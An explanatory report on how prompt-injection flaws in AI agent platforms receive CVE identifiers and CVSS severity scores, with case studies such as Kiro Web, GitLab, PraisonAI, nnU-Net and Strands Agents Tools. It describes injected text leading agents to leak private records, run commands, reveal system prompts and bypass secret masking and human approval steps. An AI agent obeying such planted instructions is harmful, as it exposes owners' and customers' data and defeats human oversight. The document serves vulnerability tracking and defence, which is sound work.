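# CVE identifiers and severity scores for prompt-injection flaws in AI agent platforms

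## Prompt injection, CVE records and how a severity score is computed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction although the system's owner meant it to be data. The term also refers to the flaw that makes the attack possible. The attack is more dangerous when the model is part of an agent, which has tools that can search records, send email or run code, because the attacker's instruction can then trigger actions inside the owner's systems.

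Software makers and security teams track flaws in a public catalogue that gives each one a number, called its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. They usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Both systems developed around conventional software, where a flaw is in the code and a patch removes it. Vendors now use the same process for prompt injections in email assistants, coding agents and agent-building platforms, and similar-looking flaws have received high scores, middling scores or no identifier at all.

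### Instructions and data in one stream

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions directly to the model. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published a record of such a flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. Any logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, by telling it to ignore its rules. The system prompt would mainly help an attacker plan further attacks.

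In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads later, such as an email, a web page or a form entry. Suppose a company has an enquiry form on its website and an agent that reads each entry, looks up the customer in the sales database and sends a reply. An attacker writes in the comments box, in ordinary English, that whoever handles the entry should also fetch other customers' records and email them to an outside address. The agent reads the entry as part of its normal work and follows the instructions, without anyone at the company clicking on anything.

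Programmers faced a similar problem long ago with SQL, a language for querying databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text into a database query, the visitor can write part of the query. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The visitor's text fills a blank only as a value, so it cannot become a command, whatever it contains.

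A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the form entry as one sequence, and infers from wording and context what to act on. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or filter suspicious text beforehand. These measures lower the attacker's success rate, but the model still has to interpret the mark, and training only makes it more likely to ignore the instructions, whereas the database provides a guarantee. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw, gives much the same reason. Models treat all instructions as legitimate, so "there is often no way for the model to differentiate" the malicious ones.

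Without tools, a model that follows a planted request can at worst write a strange or misleading reply. If an agent can query a database and send email, the same error can leak data through permissions that the owner granted on purpose. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant of this sort. It counts tool calls, workflow logic, memory and the trust boundaries between components as part of what an attacker can reach. It also treats a prompt injection as one step in a longer path to a goal such as leaking patient records, whereas a CVE record describes a single flaw.

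### From a report to a CVE record

Kiro Web, an Amazon service in which agents work inside a hosted development environment, had a flaw that affected agents using certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. If the agent repeated crafted content to the user, that content could run commands in the subscriber's environment. Whoever finds such a flaw normally reports it to the vendor first. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a set scope, then decides whether the flaw should receive one. Amazon is the CNA for its own products.

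The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the right of first refusal over assigning an identifier. That CNA is often the vendor, which then rules first on its own flaw, using criteria covered in the next section. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide for itself whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester has to open a dispute.

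Amazon reserved the identifier CVE-2026-136267 on 24 November 2026 and published the record the next day, nearly four weeks after the date of the last affected version. The rules require a CNA to publish within 72 hours of disclosing an identifier and recommend publishing within 24. A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. If every listed product is a hosted service that runs only on the vendor's servers, the record must also carry a tag indicating this. The Kiro Web record has no such tag, although its "versions" are dates and Amazon tells customers that they don't need to do anything. The CVE Program does not list a severity score among the required contents, but Amazon supplied two, one for each current version of CVSS.

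CNAs normally label the type of flaw with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue quoted above. Prompt injection is CWE-1427, listed under CWE-77, command injection. CWE-1427 covers prompts built in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's directives. But according to the catalogue, another label may suit cases where the text came from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Amazon gave the Kiro Web flaw both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the label for injected operating-system commands.

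By early December 2026, only 32 records carried CWE-1427, and not all of them belonged there. That month, IBM applied it to a flaw in its IBM i operating system that involves an unqualified library call and no language model. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which concerns where a program looks for its libraries. Counting prompt injections by CWE label therefore misses some and includes a few unrelated flaws.

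Once a record is public, other organisations add to it. About 80 minutes after Amazon published, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added three ratings from SSVC, a decision tree for setting priorities: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact. Such additions, known as enrichment, have traditionally appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Until this year, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and the affected products.

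NIST gave up that aim in April 2026. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST enriched roughly 42,000 flaws in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). It now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, that affect US federal systems, or that are in software the government has designated as critical. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's count had already passed 100,000, so enriching as many flaws as in 2025 would cover less than half of them.

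Another April change matters more for prompt injection. NIST no longer routinely provides its own severity score where the CNA has already given one, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. NIST's score used to provide a check on the vendor's. For most new flaws in commercial AI products, the vendor's score is now likely to be the only one in the record unless somebody asks NIST for another. Further changes may follow. In August, NIST asked for public comment on modernising the database, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. In September, CISA set out a plan for better CVE data, which Mascellino (2026) described in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

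Many companies that run the software use vulnerability scanners, which compare what is installed with what the records list. Tenable's *phpMyAdmin 4.x < 4.0.3 XSS (PMASA-2013-6)* (2013) checks for a flaw in a web tool for managing databases. It reads the version number that the installation reports and shows a severity score if the version is older than 4.0.3. Companies commonly set patch deadlines by severity band, with the shortest for Critical, so a tenth of a point can move a flaw into another band and change an administrator's deadline from months to days. A scanner that relies on installed versions has nothing to match when the product is a hosted service.

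### The CVSS 3.1 base score

The score most people see is the base score, and most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 use version 3.1 of the scoring system. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics. The scorer picks a value for each metric, and every value except those for Scope corresponds to a number.

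| Metric | What it asks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
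| User Interaction (UI) | Must someone other than the attacker take part? | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Does the harm reach beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component? | Unchanged or Changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness or access is lost? | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Scope is Changed when a flaw in a component under one security authority damages something under another. A security authority is whatever controls access to resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Confidentiality is rated High when all information is lost, or when the attacker gets only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password.

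Low complexity means that the attacker "can expect repeatable success". That phrase suits a bug in code better than a model that follows a planted instruction only some of the time, and no metric measures how often an attack succeeds. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer has to assume that configuration. Amazon therefore rated the Kiro Web flaw Low for complexity, even though the flaw depended on which model the agent used.

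The vector is the string that records the answers. The equations combine the numbers as follows, where ISS is the impact sub-score and Roundup means rounding up to one decimal place:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − [(1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, Scope Changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score = 0 if Impact ≤ 0; otherwise
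  Scope Unchanged: Roundup(minimum of [Impact + Exploitability] and 10)
  Scope Changed:   Roundup(minimum of [1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)] and 10)
```

The severity bands are None for 0.0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical for 9.0 to 10.0.

Cross-site scripting, an ordinary web flaw, shows how a vector is put together. An attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in a visitor's browser, for instance by persuading the visitor to follow a prepared link. The usual vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R because the attack comes over the network, is easy, and requires the visitor's help but no account. It ends with S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N. Scope is Changed because the flaw is in the website but the harm occurs in the browser. Confidentiality and integrity impacts are Low because some information leaks and some can be altered, and availability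 impact is None because nothing stops working.

ISS is 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1), or 0.3916. Impact is 7.52 × 0.3626, minus a term too small to affect the rounded result, which gives 2.727. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.835. The two add up to 5.562. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 6.007, which is rounded up to one decimal place for a score of 6.1, or Medium. Intruder's *CVE-2013-1937* (2013), an entry for a flaw of this kind in phpMyAdmin, lists the same components and score. The entry is also tagged "disputed" because a third party reported that nobody could exploit the flaw, but the base score does not account for such disputes.

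With Scope Unchanged, the same answers would yield 5.4. The choice of Scope can matter more for a serious flaw. Amazon scored the Kiro Web flaw at 8.8. It gave the same four exploitability answers as for the web flaw above, but rated Scope as Unchanged and all three impacts as High. If it had rated Scope as Changed, the score would have been 9.6, raising the flaw's severity from High to Critical.

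The equations also limit what a pure data leak can score. The worst case is an easy remote attack that needs no account or user involvement and exposes all data, but doesn't alter data or interrupt service. With Scope Unchanged, this attack scores 7.5, or 6.5 if a user must take part. With Scope Changed and no user involvement, it scores 8.6. Prompt injections against office assistants are often data leaks, so their scores depend heavily on the User Interaction and Scope metrics.

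Different vectors can produce the same score. IBM's library flaw also scored 8.8, though its attacker needs an account but no help from a user, and the reverse is true for Kiro Web. CVSS assigns both conditions the same constant, 0.62, so swapping one for the other leaves the score unchanged. The vector therefore contains far more information than the score. But even the vector may not distinguish well between attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that the CVSS 3.1 metrics varied too little when applied to such attacks one at a time.

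*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs where the equation's constants came from. The volunteers who maintain CVSS described a set of real flaws as vectors and sorted them by severity. Contracted mathematicians then fitted an equation to those judgements, though nobody has published a reason for its fifteenth power. The volunteers then checked a sample of the other vectors, out of 2,592 possible.

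To test the result, Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 vectors in pairs. Those vectors accounted for 90 per cent of the flaws in the NVD, and the cross-site scripting vector above was among the four most common. The team merged the answers into one ranking and measured how far the official scores were from the nearest scale consistent with that ranking. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

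That is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinion, but the study did not set out to measure whether that opinion tracks the harm that flaws do. It also did not test the step that causes most of the trouble for agents, which is choosing the values for a real flaw, because the experts received finished vectors.

### Temporal and environmental adjustments

The base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all the places where people run the software, and it does not change over time. Two further groups of metrics adjust it. The temporal metrics multiply the base score by three factors: the maturity of exploit code (from 0.91 for unproven to 1 for high), the state of the remedy (from 0.95 for an official fix to 1 for none) and confidence in the report (from 0.92 to 1). The cross-site scripting flaw has only demonstration exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed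 report, so its temporal score is 6.1 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 1, which rounds up to 5.5. No factor exceeds 1, so the temporal score can never be higher than the base score, even when a flaw is widely exploited. The lowest values for all three factors reduce the score by only about a fifth.

The organisation that runs the software sets the environmental metrics. It can override any base metric to reflect its own set-up. A company whose agent can't send email might lower the confidentiality rating of a flaw that leaks data by email. The organisation can also weight confidentiality, integrity and availability by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on how much each matters to it. The equation repeats the base calculation with the new values and caps the modified ISS at 0.915. With Scope Changed, the last term of the impact formula becomes 3.25 × (0.9731 × modified ISS − 0.02)^13. Any temporal factors then apply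 to the result.

A company that gives confidentiality the high weight would raise the cross-site scripting flaw's score from 6.1 to 6.8. It could not raise the Kiro Web flaw's score this way. That flaw's three High ratings already put its ISS at the cap, 0.915 to three decimals, so extra weight on any of them has no effect.

Few readers of a CVE record see these adjustments. FIRST notes that suppliers typically publish only the base metrics, and it leaves the environmental metrics to users because they know their own systems best. This is awkward when an agent runs on someone else's platform, since the user may not know what protections the vendor has in place.

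### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, and the NVD supports it alongside 3.1. It replaces the equations above with a method in which a vector's score depends on its place among ranked groups of vectors. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the new version also replaces Scope with two sets of ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, one for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and one for any subsequent systems that the attack also harms (SC, SI, SA). This is clearer for agents because the scorer must rate the harm to the agent separately from the harm to the mailbox or database behind it, though someone still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

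The new version divides user interaction into Passive and Active and adds a metric, Attack Requirements, that records whether the attack depends on conditions in the target. The Kiro Web flaw's score falls from 8.8 under version 3.1 to 7.5 under the new version. Amazon marked Attack Requirements as Present, probably because the attack worked only with certain models, a condition the 3.1 vector did not record. It rated user interaction as Active and the effect on subsequent systems as None. By contrast, VulnCheck's score for the OpsTree flaw rises from 4.3 to 5.3.

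The temporal group becomes the Threat group and keeps only the exploit maturity metric. A score based only on base metrics is called CVSS-B, and one that also includes threat and environmental metrics is called CVSS-BTE. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the calculation uses worst-case values when threat or environmental values are missing.

Version 4.0 also adds six supplemental metrics, two of which bear directly on agents. Automatable records whether an attacker can automate exploitation on a large scale, according to Rapid7's (2023) summary. Value Density rates how much the attacker gains from a single exploit as Diffused or Concentrated. The first would reflect a planted instruction that an attacker can submit to thousands of web forms by script, and the second an agent with access to a whole customer database. But the supplemental metrics "do not modify the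 final score", in FIRST's words, and suppliers may leave them out, as Amazon did when it left all six undefined for Kiro Web.

### Severity and risk

FIRST's user guide for CVSS version 3.1 has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", which is meant to prevent a common misreading, and FIRST (2023) repeats the point about base scores in the version 4.0 guide. Severity here means how bad the flaw is if someone exploits it and how technically easy it is to exploit. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation stands to lose.

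*Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a commentary by Spain's national response team, INCIBE-CERT, concludes that nobody should use CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* likewise makes users responsible for adding threat information and local context, and warns that skipping this step can lead to poor priorities. Other schemes aim to supply some of the missing information. EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation within 30 days, and AIVSS is a proposed scheme specifically for agents.

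The specification also lists factors that version 3.1 scores leave out, even when every optional metric is filled in. These include monetary losses, threats to life or property, and the number of customers on a product line. Amazon's score of 8.8 for Kiro Web therefore doesn't depend on how many subscribers the product has.

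## When a prompt injection qualifies for a CVE identifier

Before Amazon published a score for the Kiro Web flaw, it decided that the flaw was a vulnerability and deserved an identifier. The CVE Program leaves that decision largely to the CNA's judgement. The program's rules contain little specific to artificial intelligence, and some of the general provisions lead to different answers for prompt injections.

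### What the rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone break a security policy, whether the policy is written down or only implied. Prompt injection fits this second part easily. If a company lets an agent read its sales database and a stranger obtains the records through a web form, that violates an implicit policy even if no document forbids it. Conditions and behaviours can have several causes, so a CNA can recognise a vulnerability without deciding whether the model or the software around it is at fault.

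Behaviour with no security impact should not qualify for a CVE identifier. Writing a rude poem on request, for example, would not alone qualify a chatbot's behaviour. The OpsTree flaw is a borderline case because the attacker learned only the assistant's instructions, but VulnCheck treated that as a small loss of confidentiality and assigned an identifier.

Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope, it should assign an identifier if the flaw is public or soon will be. It should also disclose the flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier needs to take action or assess the risk. The rules use "should" for these recommendations and reserve "must" for obligations, so a vendor that declines to assign an identifier to a flaw in its own product usually breaks no binding rule.

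A binding rule bars a CNA from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and its examples include cloud services and artificial intelligence. The rule dates back at least to version 4.0.0 of May 2024, since the change lists for the two later versions don't mention it. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning, so that people have a way to refer to the problem.

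Two other provisions matter for defences against prompt injection. The CVE Program revised both in version 4.2.0, which has been in force since August 2026. Under the first, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Filters for injected text are imperfect in this sense, so a researcher who rewords an attack until the filter misses it often won't have found a vulnerability that qualifies.

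The second provision, on default settings, is more favourable to researchers. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or leads to surprising, poorly documented behaviour. But if an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the defaults, the result should not count. Customers choose the tools and permissions on agent platforms, so a vendor can argue that this exception applies because the customer created the dangerous combination.

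The rules also allow a once-normal practice to become a vulnerability as expectations change. The CVE Program gives the example of plain-text protocols, which send data unencrypted. Agents that run commands without asking may be another example. In October 2026, VulnCheck assigned identifiers to flaws in Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, two agents that would run commands planted in web pages. Both records, which the Common Weakness Enumeration listing reproduces, cite the lack of an allow-list or a human approval step.

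### If the vendor declines

If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for when the supplier decides that there is none.

The 72-hour deadlines that follow a vendor's refusal or silence apply only to flaws that are already public. The CVE Program rules set no comparable deadline for disputes over unpublished flaws, so researchers who want a quick decision have a reason to publish, possibly before the vendor has fixed the flaw.

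Version 4.2.0 made two changes that help researchers. First, if a vendor accepts that a flaw exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, researchers can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one, or assign it themselves if they are a CNA with a suitable scope. Previously, they might have had to open a dispute. Second, each CNA must accept requests without terms that would obstruct assigning an identifier or publishing the record. If a vendor's only channel is, for example, a bounty programme that forbids disclosure, the vendor gives up its right to decide first.

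The CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, discussed permanently disputed records at its meeting on 1 October 2025. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred the current policy of showing both positions on the record and letting users judge.

### Services that only the vendor can fix

The rules make flaws in hosted services eligible for CVE identifiers, even though administrators have no version to replace. The tag for such records is "exclusively-hosted-service", and the CNA must leave it off when the flaw also affects software that customers install. Administrators could use the tag to filter out records that need no patch, but they would miss untagged ones such as Kiro Web's.

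When the vendor hosts the agent platform, customers don't have to install the fix, which weakens one reason for assigning an identifier. But they may still need to assess the risk, which the CVE rules also count as a reason. Even after the vendor fixes the flaw, a company whose agent leaked customer records has to find out what was taken, tell the people affected and perhaps replace passwords. The potential for significant harm is a separate reason to assign an identifier, whoever installs the patch.

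Vendors differ on whether to assign identifiers to prompt-injection flaws. The Kiro Web flaw received one, but PipeLeak and ForcedLeak, two flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, did not. Few of the flaws that get identifiers seem to be in purely hosted products. Kiro Web is the only such product in a sample of 20 records filed under CWE-1427 in 2026, ten from a listing in October and ten from one in December.

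### Model or application

CNAs have had little official guidance on prompt injection. In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI Working Group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading should get identifiers. According to the Board's minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Participants discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. The August 2026 rules list six other documents that CNAs may need to consult, but not the playbook.

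NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the same position and divides proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, and NVIDIA would assign identifiers to that software. Others describe tampered weights or datasets, which it would leave to supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical behaviour that NVIDIA regards as common to models, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to adversarial inputs.

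NVIDIA proposes two tests for any remaining case. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects almost all cases to fail both tests. Its one exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because those weights are a specific artefact that people can track.

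NVIDIA supports its argument by comparing attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database bit by bit. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the attacker's query. But the comparison doesn't extend to the remedy, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. A developer who follows all the available advice may still have an agent that sometimes follows planted instructions, and it would be odd to call that an application defect if no application could avoid it.

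A developer who deploys an agent controls what it can do after a successful prompt injection. The team behind nnU-Net, an image segmentation program, used a Claude agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. A setting in their workflow let any logged-in GitHub user trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's text went straight into the prompt. The agent could run commands, comment on the issue and relabel it. GitHub assigned CVE-2026-44246 to nnU-Net rather than to Claude or the add-on that ran it. This seems right, because another project could use the same model and add-on more safely by restricting who can trigger the agent.

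Two flaws in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's library of tools for agents, are even clearer examples. In one, a crafted prompt could turn off the masking that hid passwords and keys, and in the other, it could bypass the human approval required before the agent ran Python code. In both cases, the model had access to controls that were supposed to restrict it. A developer can remove that access without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

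The CVE Program has a general rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, and it can be applied to language models. The CNA has to consider whether there is a secure way to use that functionality:

- If there is, every known vulnerable implementation must get its own identifier.
- If there isn't, one identifier must cover them all.
- If the CNA is uncertain, each implementation should get its own.

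A CNA that believes permissions and approval steps can make an agent secure would assign a separate identifier to each carelessly built application. If it believes nothing can make an agent secure, it would have to issue a single identifier for the underlying problem, which would be of little use to an administrator because it would apply to nearly every product with a language model in it. Being unsure is probably the most defensible position for now, and an unsure CNA would also assign separate identifiers to applications.

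Another rule could lead vendors to pass a report back and forth. If a vendor that is a CNA finds a flaw in a component supplied by another company, it must notify that company and let it decide first, provided that company is also a CNA. An application vendor that blames the model would therefore have to refer the report to the model's maker, which could use NVIDIA's reasoning to reply that the fault is in the application.

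The attack on Kiro Web depended on which model the agent used, so it is a partial exception to NVIDIA's view that such weaknesses are common to all models. But Amazon described the flaw as improper sanitisation in Kiro Web, which still puts the defect in the application.

The most workable definition of the defect is a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action, with no check that still works when the model has been fooled. The model's behaviour makes the path dangerous, but the developer can close it. This definition is less helpful when the product needs the path. An email assistant, for example, needs to read messages from strangers and access the user's files, and removing either ability would make it much less useful. If the vendor can only improve a filter or retrain the model, it has grounds to refuse an identifier under the rule on imperfect detection.

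### The case for assigning one anyway

Another approach is to ask who needs the identifier. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system. Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first. Their descriptions suggest a low threshold for assigning an identifier, although neither was talking about prompt injection. If several organisations have to discuss and respond to the same problem, they need a name for it, even if they disagree about its cause.

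Keller argues in *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, that the lack of an accepted standard for AI vulnerabilities leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven fixes. Zafran sells vulnerability-management products, so it has an interest in more flaws having identifiers. But the point is sound, because defenders use CVE identifiers to match advisories with scanner results and patches from different suppliers.

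AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes adapting the CVE process to machine-learning flaws that fall outside the classic definition of a vulnerability. It makes only the changes its author thought necessary. He acknowledged that the process was mostly untested. AI Village tried parts of it in its second Generative Red Team, an exercise in attacking AI models.

The objection to a generous policy is that it produces records nobody can use. NVIDIA argues that identifiers for general model behaviour add noise without giving anyone something to act on. CNAs are also short of time. Participants in the July forum described more duplicate reports, more false positives and workloads that were hard to sustain. In its guidance on finding flaws with AI, the CVE Program advises against assigning an identifier if the vulnerable set-up is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world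 security. This can be reconciled with the rule about erring on the side of assignment, because that rule applies to unclear cases, not to clear but unimportant ones.

A CVE record is generally more useful when the software's users have to act on it. The Strands record on masked secrets is useful because developers had to upgrade the library and replace any credentials that their agents could have exposed. The nnU-Net record is less useful because the project had to change its own workflow, but people who only run the program on their images probably didn't have to do anything.

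### GitLab and the private issue

GitLab is a platform where developers store code and discuss problems in threads called issues, some of which are private. CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab, which is its own CNA, published the record in February 2025. The flaw clearly meets the definition because GitLab restricts who may read a private issue and the attacker bypassed that restriction. Organisations running GitLab on their own servers also had to upgrade, so they needed to know about the flaw.

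The description gives the technique and the result, but it doesn't identify the defect, because it omits which feature read the attacker's text and how the contents got out. GitLab labelled the flaw CWE-1427. In August 2025, the NVD entered a code for flaws with too little information to classify, according to yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303*, a copy of the NVD entry.

GitLab and the NVD also scored the flaw differently. OSV's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives GitLab's vector, and yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) gives the NVD's. They disagree on two metrics:

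| | GitLab | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | High | Low |
| Integrity | High | None |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The scores are fairly close only because the two disagreements shift them in opposite directions. Combining the NVD's answer on complexity with GitLab's on integrity would give 7.3, in the High band, while the reverse combination would give 4.8. The NVD's answer on integrity fits the description better, because the description mentions only a leak. Complexity is harder to judge. GitLab may have been thinking of the model's unreliability, or of a condition it left out of the description.

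GitLab itself has rated attack complexity inconsistently. In October 2026, it published CVE-2026-96893, a flaw in which injected content could make an agent run commands in another user's name. This time it rated complexity Low and every other metric the same as in 2025, so the score was 7.3.

CISA also assessed the 2024 flaw and rated its technical impact as total, the higher of two possible values, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025).

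### PraisonAI and the lax filter

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, includes a filter that runs six checks on text before it reaches the model, looking for things such as attempts to override instructions or manipulate payments. The filter rated a text as Critical only if at least three checks matched, and by default it blocked only Critical texts. A simple attempt to override the agent's instructions matched one check. The filter rated it High, logged it and passed it to the model unchanged. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-61439* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which recommends a one-line change that makes the filter block High texts as well.

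VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-61439 to this flaw in July 2026 and classified it under CWE-1188, the label for an insecure default (OSV, *CVE-2026-61439*, 2026). That classification helps explain why the flaw qualifies. The filter detected the attack but let it through anyway, which a developer who had switched on the filter would not expect. If an attacker had instead found wording that none of the six checks detected, this would have been a bypass of an imperfect detector, which normally doesn't qualify.

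PraisonAI has a High-severity record because its filter was weak, but a framework with no filter would let through the same texts and more, and might well get no record. The advisory's justification is that the filter created a "false sense of security". That is a reasonable basis for an identifier, since developers who relied on the filter needed to upgrade or change the setting. The record doesn't mean that PraisonAI was more exposed than its competitors, or that the fixed version is immune to prompt injection.

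The score has a similar problem. VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality as High, which gives 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61439* (2026). But the advisory acknowledges that the outcome depends on what the agent can do. If the agent has no secrets or tools, an attack can do little harm. In late November, OffSeq listed no known exploitation and an EPSS estimate of 0.3 per cent.

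VulnCheck had published another record, CVE-2026-60086, a day earlier for what appears to be the same default. OSV's *CVE-2026-60086* (2026) lists the same fixed version, 4.6.78, but a different type of flaw, CWE-693 (protection mechanism failure). VulnCheck also assessed the harm differently, as a low loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. The resulting score was 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 and, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60086* (2026), 5.3 under version 3. The same CNA thus apparently gave one setting two identifiers and two severity bands within 24 hours. The rules forbid separate identifiers for fully interdependent flaws, and according to a comment in the advisory, GitHub staff had raised the issue of a duplicate.

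The CVE rules recommend separate identifiers for flaws that can be fixed independently, even if the flaws are similar. In Eclipse Theia, a development environment, an attacker could plant instructions in prompt-template files or in the names of files and folders. The Eclipse Foundation gave these two flaws separate identifiers in June 2026, although they had the same score and the same release fixed both. Developers could have fixed either flaw without fixing the other.

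### How CNAs label prompt injections, and how many there are

Neither PraisonAI record carries CWE-1427, although both have "Prompt Injection" in their titles. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the label in June 2024, and the Common Weakness Enumeration still lists it as incomplete. According to its mapping notes, CNAs may also need another label for jailbreaking and for sensitive information inserted by accident.

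CNAs apply CWE-1427 to indirect prompt injections, the main concern for agents, even though a strict reading of the notes' caveat about untrusted third-party sources would exclude many of them. VulnCheck assigned only CWE-1427 to the flaws in Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, and described both as indirect prompt injection. The Eclipse Foundation added CWE-829, which covers functionality from an untrusted source, to its two Theia records.

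Other CNAs choose the parent category, CWE-77 (command injection). It is much older and more familiar, and it fits well when injected text triggers a command. The CNA also doesn't have to decide whether the text came from a user or a third party. But anyone searching for prompt injections can't separate these records from ordinary command injections.

Some records carry CWE-1427 by mistake. The record for IBM's library flaw is one, and Johnson Controls appears to have made the same error in November 2026 when it labeled a flaw that let attackers make an installer load the wrong files. In other records, the label is only loosely relevant. The record for MCP Calculate Server, a tool that does arithmetic for agents, is titled "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution). The program ran mathematical expressions as code without checking them, which is dangerous whether or not a language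 model is involved.

The number of records with the label in the Common Weakness Enumeration listing grew from 19 in mid-October 2026 to 32 in early December. In the sample of 20, the product's maker assigned ten of the identifiers, VulnCheck six, GitHub three and the vulnerability database VulDB one. Many of these products are small open-source projects, which are seldom CNAs, so an outside organisation often decides whether to assign an identifier.

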